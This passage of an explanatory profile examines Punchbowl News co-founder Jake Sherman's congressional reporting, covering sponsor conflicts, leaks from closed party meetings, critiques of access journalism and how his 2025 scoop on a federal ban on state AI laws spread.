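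Sherman and Palmer told CJR that their events followed practices that other Washington outlets had pioneered. This is true, and Semafor's revenue shows how common the business has become, but it doesn't explain why they left out IBM's interest in Albany. They also called themselves "conveners" who ease partisan hostility by bringing people together. That is a reasonable defence of interviewing a cabinet secretary, but it has little to do with giving the sponsor a turn on stage afterwards.

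Punchbowl declined to comment on the skybox. CJR said that Sherman and Palmer repeatedly declined to engage with ethical questions, even when its reporter told them that other journalists in the Capitol were uncomfortable about the game. Sherman did ask, "Who in DC doesn't have a stake in the outcome of anything?" They also would not discuss the company's revenue. When asked where the money for the townhouse came from, they said only that they owned it "in a personal capacity".

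They had been more forthcoming at the ISOJ symposium a year earlier. Both said that sponsors did not interfere with what Punchbowl published, and Palmer argued that it would lose its readers if its reporting were not fair and accurate. Her argument works well for predictions, because lobbyists will notice if Punchbowl says a bill has the votes and it fails. Readers are much less likely to notice a question that nobody asked. Sherman said he had never hesitated about "taking the head off" a source he worked with closely. The Schock story supports him, but Schock was not an advertiser, so it doesn't show how Sherman would treat one.

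CJR did not identify any story that Punchbowl changed, delayed or dropped for a sponsor, and neither of CJR's two cases is evidence that it did. But the founders did go easy on a sponsor in public at the IBM event, which is a reason to look closely at the newsletter when a sponsor has a stake in the news.

In one such case, UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest health insurer in the United States, sponsored the edition of 1 January 2026. The lead item was about the end of federal subsidies that help people buy health insurance. Sherman and two colleagues wrote that millions of Americans would lose coverage or pay far more, and explained how Republicans were split over what to do. They also described television ads pressing senators to extend the subsidies, but did not name who had paid for them. Nothing connects that omission to UnitedHealth, but many of Punchbowl's readers are lobbyists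 who would have wanted to know who paid for the ads.

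## How does Sherman report on Congress now, in print and on air?

In the lead item of that New Year's Day edition, Sherman, Andrew Desiderio and John Bresnahan predicted that a three-year extension of the insurance subsidies would pass the House and then fail in the Senate. They wrote that Senate Majority Leader John Thune might then get the chance to take up a smaller compromise, and that Speaker Mike Johnson would have to decide whether to let the House vote on it. Near the end of the edition, Sherman alone signed a list of new lobbying contracts, which included Netflix's hiring of a former chief Republican lawyer of the House Judiciary Committee to lobby on antitrust. Punchbowl News sends out its three editions five days a week.

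Sherman told Sundberg in April 2025 that he works in the Capitol five days a week and has no desk at Punchbowl's office. He deals with the White House over legislation but does not cover it daily. Blake Hounshell, a former managing editor of Politico, told CJR that Sherman "lives for the micro-dramas of incremental movements on Capitol Hill."

In 2022, Sherman and Anna Palmer recorded their podcast at 5 a.m. and sent the first newsletter after 6. They worked late into the night when Congress had important votes or Punchbowl had an event. Between editions, Sherman posted news on Twitter (now X) if a competitor might get it before the next newsletter.

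He also interviews people on stage. By 2022, he and Palmer had interviewed Mitch McConnell, Republican senator Susan Collins and Pete Buttigieg, then the transportation secretary, at Punchbowl events. Punchbowl News has since listed him for nine sessions at its own conference, on subjects from taxes and lobbying under Trump to college sports, including a live edition of the podcast, The Daily Punch. Hundreds of paying subscribers join a monthly video call to ask the reporters questions, and the reporters sometimes get story ideas from it.

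### On television

Sherman is a contributor to NBC News, according to his conference biography, which means he is a regular commentator whose main job is elsewhere. He appears almost daily "across all of the network's platforms", according to Punchbowl. The biography is undated, but it lists 14 years of work alongside Palmer and Bresnahan. Palmer joined Politico in 2011, so Punchbowl probably wrote the biography in about 2025. That date fits with one of his conference sessions, which was about that year's tax fight.

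Other descriptions add MSNBC. DiConsiglio named both networks in February 2021, and Sherman's speakers' bureau, Leading Authorities, still names them on an undated page. The bureau has probably updated the page since the 2024 election, because it refers to Trump's "first term", but it still uses MSNBC's old name. The channel is now called MS NOW and belongs to Versant, which is separate from NBC's owner.

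Sherman was therefore an NBC News contributor in about 2025 and probably still is. It is unclear whether he has any role at MS NOW. He does not appear in Versant's *MS NOW to Add New Programming to Its Lineup Beginning in June* (2026), but it is mainly about anchors, so his absence is weak evidence that he has no role there.

### The Huffman meeting

Sherman is best known in the Capitol for reporting on closed party meetings while they are still going on. CJR described a meeting in the autumn of 2021 at which Nancy Pelosi updated House Democrats on a $3.5 trillion budget plan while reporters waited outside, unable to hear through the thick double doors. To test support for a separate infrastructure bill, she asked everyone who planned to vote for it to stand. Sherman tweeted about her request at 10:57 a.m., and then added, "Almost everyone stood up."

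Sherman was in the hallway with other reporters while someone in the meeting texted him. He immediately tweeted the news to his 350,000 followers, who included House members as well as journalists standing near him. Jared Huffman, a California Democrat, took the floor and asked whoever was leaking to stop, which Sherman also tweeted, at 11:12.

That afternoon Huffman called the leaker a "schmuck" and a "coward" and suggested the person wanted to show Democrats in disarray. Sherman replied a minute later, "They like transparency."

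Neither explanation is convincing. A room in which almost everyone stands up for a bill is not in disarray, and a member who cared about transparency could have posted the news under his own name. Perhaps the leaker wanted to pressure the few who had stayed in their seats, or to be on good terms with a reporter who could be useful later. In his January 2021 interview with CJR, Sherman said more generally that people talk to reporters they consider fair and tough because "they want to get their side of the story in."

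This is a good reason for a politician to give an interview, but it is a problem when the source is anonymous, because readers who don't know whose side they are getting can't take that into account. In the tweets that CJR quoted, Sherman did not describe his source at all, even as "a member" or "an aide". The facts seem to have been right, and Huffman's complaint more or less confirmed them.

Readers learned something useful about the bill from these tweets, but not enough to know whether it would pass. That depended partly on the few Democrats who had stayed seated, and the tweets did not name them.

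### Baumgartner's demand

Republicans lost the House in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Two days later Michael Baumgartner, a first-term Republican from Washington State, wrote on X that Sherman was "the slimiest member of the DC press corps" and conspired with attention seekers to leak the party's strategy. Baumgartner said he would vote only for leadership candidates who refused Sherman all interviews, on or off the record, for as long as Sherman kept leaking the party's meetings. Fiallo (2026) reported in *Republican Rep Makes Unhinged Demand in Meltdown Over Leaks* that Sherman answered a similar post with "lol".

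Baumgartner also said he would ask conservative policy groups to name and score members who gave reporters inside access, according to Raw Story's *‘Frame this’* (2026). Other journalists mostly made fun of him. Erik Wasson of Bloomberg wrote, "GOP didn't lose the midterms because of Jake Sherman." Olivia Beavers of the Wall Street Journal told Baumgartner she looked forward to getting around whatever safeguard he came up with.

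Baumgartner had a reasonable complaint, which the jokes didn't address. Members who expect to read their words on X within minutes will be less candid with one another, and a party that has just lost an election needs to discuss why. But his remedy was poor. He could see whether a leader had given Punchbowl an interview, but not who was texting Sherman from the back of the room. A candidate who kept the promise would also lose a way to reach other House Republicans, since members of Congress read Punchbowl.

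On Tuesday, 10 November, House Republicans held another closed meeting. Sherman soon reported on X that Baumgartner had urged his colleagues not to tell reporters what was happening. Baumgartner had also recommended meeting in a SCIF, a secure room for sensitive government information. Forster (2026), in *Republican Rep Humiliated by Leak to His Least Favorite Reporter*, doubted that this would help, because the leakers were Baumgartner's own colleagues. Meeting in a SCIF would probably have ended the live reports, since phones aren't allowed inside, but members could still have told Sherman about the meeting afterward.

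Mia Camille McCarthy of Politico also had sources in the room. In a post included in *Leaks reveal Republican 'bellyaching' over leaks* (Hilden, 2026), she wrote that they had told her someone asked Jim Jordan and Steve Scalise about leaks, and that both said they hated them. Her post supports Sherman's report that leaks came up. It also shows another weakness in Baumgartner's plan, because the same news could have come out through Politico even if every Republican had stopped talking to Sherman.

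The member who leaked Baumgartner's speech may have wanted to embarrass him or to show that his threat had failed. Readers gained less than they had from the Pelosi report. They learned that leaks had become an issue while Republicans were choosing their leaders, but not who was likely to win. Sherman was also reporting on a man who had just attacked him, and he tagged Baumgartner in the post.

### Insiders and everyone else

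Several journalists interviewed for CJR's 2022 profile worried about this kind of news even when it is accurate. Paul Kane thought much of it reached lobbyists and investors rather than the public. Jonathan Salant, then Washington correspondent for the Newark Star-Ledger, complained of "a lot fewer questions about policy" and more interest in who attacked first. Adam Piore, who wrote the profile and had covered Congress for a New Jersey paper in the 1990s, recalled that reporters then often asked about local matters, such as whether a bill had money to fix a congested bridge.

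In December 2021, Piore watched Bresnahan report a typical Punchbowl story. Senator Ted Cruz was blocking 32 nominees for ambassadorships and State Department posts to force a vote on sanctions over a Russian gas pipeline. Bresnahan followed him to an elevator and asked whether he would release all of them in exchange for the vote. Cruz said he would release only some, and Punchbowl reported this that evening. Piore thought it "pretty incremental", but several subscribers told him that such details made the newsletter useful. This one could matter a good deal to a company or embassy waiting on one of the nominees, though it would not have helped a general reader decide whether the sanctions were a good idea.

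Edward Wasserman, a journalism professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was more concerned about accountability. He said political coverage had always been "the governing class talking to itself and the rest of us eavesdropping". The public learned what was going on through that eavesdropping, and he thought journalists were giving up some of it.

In his 2021 interview with CJR, Sherman defended access journalism, reporting that depends on close, continuing relations with the powerful people it covers. He asked whether he was supposed to cover Congress without talking to Pelosi or McConnell. He said the term "access journalism" implies that reporters let wrongdoing pass, but he pointed to his stories about misconduct, including one on Florida congressman Matt Gaetz's use of government money.

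He also brought up criticism for attending a happy hour with John Boehner, the former Speaker. Sherman said 75 or 80 people were there, including representatives from every outlet, during a Republican policy retreat that Politico had sent him to cover. A media reporter then asked him for examples of critical coverage of Boehner, which he found strange because he and Bresnahan had written so often that Boehner was weak.

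These examples are a fair answer to the charge that access makes a reporter soft, but they don't address Salant's and Wasserman's worries about what reporters choose to cover and who gets to read it. Sherman said openly that if a congressman claimed the world was flat, Punchbowl's readers would not hear about it unless it affected whether something got done. That rule keeps out a lot of noise, but also most of what a member does for his district.

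Wasserman's complaint is only partly right about Sherman. Anyone can read his posts on X and the free morning newsletter, but an outsider may struggle to follow them. In the 2021 tweet about Pelosi, Sherman called the infrastructure bill "the BIF" without explaining the initials. He told Sundberg that readers are the customers and that a news company has to provide what they want. Punchbowl's readers are mostly people with business before Congress.

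Sherman's best reply to critics such as Wasserman is that other people pass on his news. He told CJR that he explains what McConnell is about to do and why, and that partisans then "key off" his reporting to argue for voting McConnell out. If so, people who never read Punchbowl can still benefit from its reporting.

### How one AI story travelled

A story from November 2025 gives this claim some support. Republicans had tried that year to stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. They first proposed a ten-year ban, then cut it to five years and applied it only to states seeking federal broadband grants. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from a large budget bill. The ban's supporters wanted one national policy instead of fifty state policies. According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats, 38 states adopted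 or enacted about 100 AI measures that year.

On Monday, 17 November, Punchbowl asked Scalise, the House majority leader, about technology measures in the annual defence bill. Congress treats this bill as one it must pass, so leaders often attach unrelated proposals to it. "We're still looking at trying to do that," he said of overriding state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz and others had already said they would try again. Punchbowl's report added that House leaders were trying too and might use the defence bill to do it.

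Sherman shared the scoop with Ben Brody and Diego Areas Munhoz. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposed the plan, quoted the opening of the story under all three names in its press release *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025). The bylines don't show which of them questioned Scalise. The reporters were sceptical about his chances and wrote that it would be "a really big lift", because he needed votes from some of the members who had stopped the earlier attempt and had little time to win them over.

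Late that same Monday, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the provision "a poison pill" and promised to block it, according to *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Trade reporters then took the news to people who might not read Punchbowl. StateScoop, which covers technology in state government, reported Scalise's remarks. Mitchell (2025), in *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges*, told defence industry readers that opponents were rushing to block the plan for the second time that year.

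Donald Trump joined in on Tuesday, calling for a single federal standard and suggesting it go in the defence bill, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Two days later Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a letter urging his party's senators to oppose the whole defence bill (Senator Markey's office, 2025). The Progressive Caucus voted to oppose any such language in the bill. Smart Cities Dive, a news site about local government, said Scalise's comments had prompted a wave of opposition, including a letter from 280 state lawmakers.

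On 2 December, fifteen days after the story, Scalise gave up on putting the measure in the defence bill. Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that he told reporters the bill "wasn't the best place" for it but that Republicans were still looking at others. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) described fierce opposition from several Republican lawmakers and governors as well as Democrats. A year later, in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), the publication Transformer described three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law or would override stronger state laws.

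Punchbowl's story warned opponents early, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Trump's post would have alerted them a day later anyway. Bloomberg's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) dated the campaign's public start to that post. The opponents also had experience, having won 99–1 in July.

The episode is better evidence for Sherman's claim that people act on his reporting. An advocacy group reprinted the story to rally opponents, and within weeks the argument had reached legislators far from Washington. Most of those involved were politicians or professional advocates rather than ordinary voters, but not all were Punchbowl's usual customers. It also helped that Scalise spoke on the record, because readers knew whose plan it was and could judge why he might want to talk about it. They couldn't do that with the texts from Pelosi's meeting.

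Sherman and his colleagues reported that supporters of a ban on state AI laws feared conflicting rules would slow the technology down, while some Democrats and conservative Republicans wanted federal rules in place first. The story does not reveal Sherman's own opinion on AI policy, and no statement of it has come to light. Technology companies sponsor Punchbowl, but opponents of the industry's plan reprinted the story.
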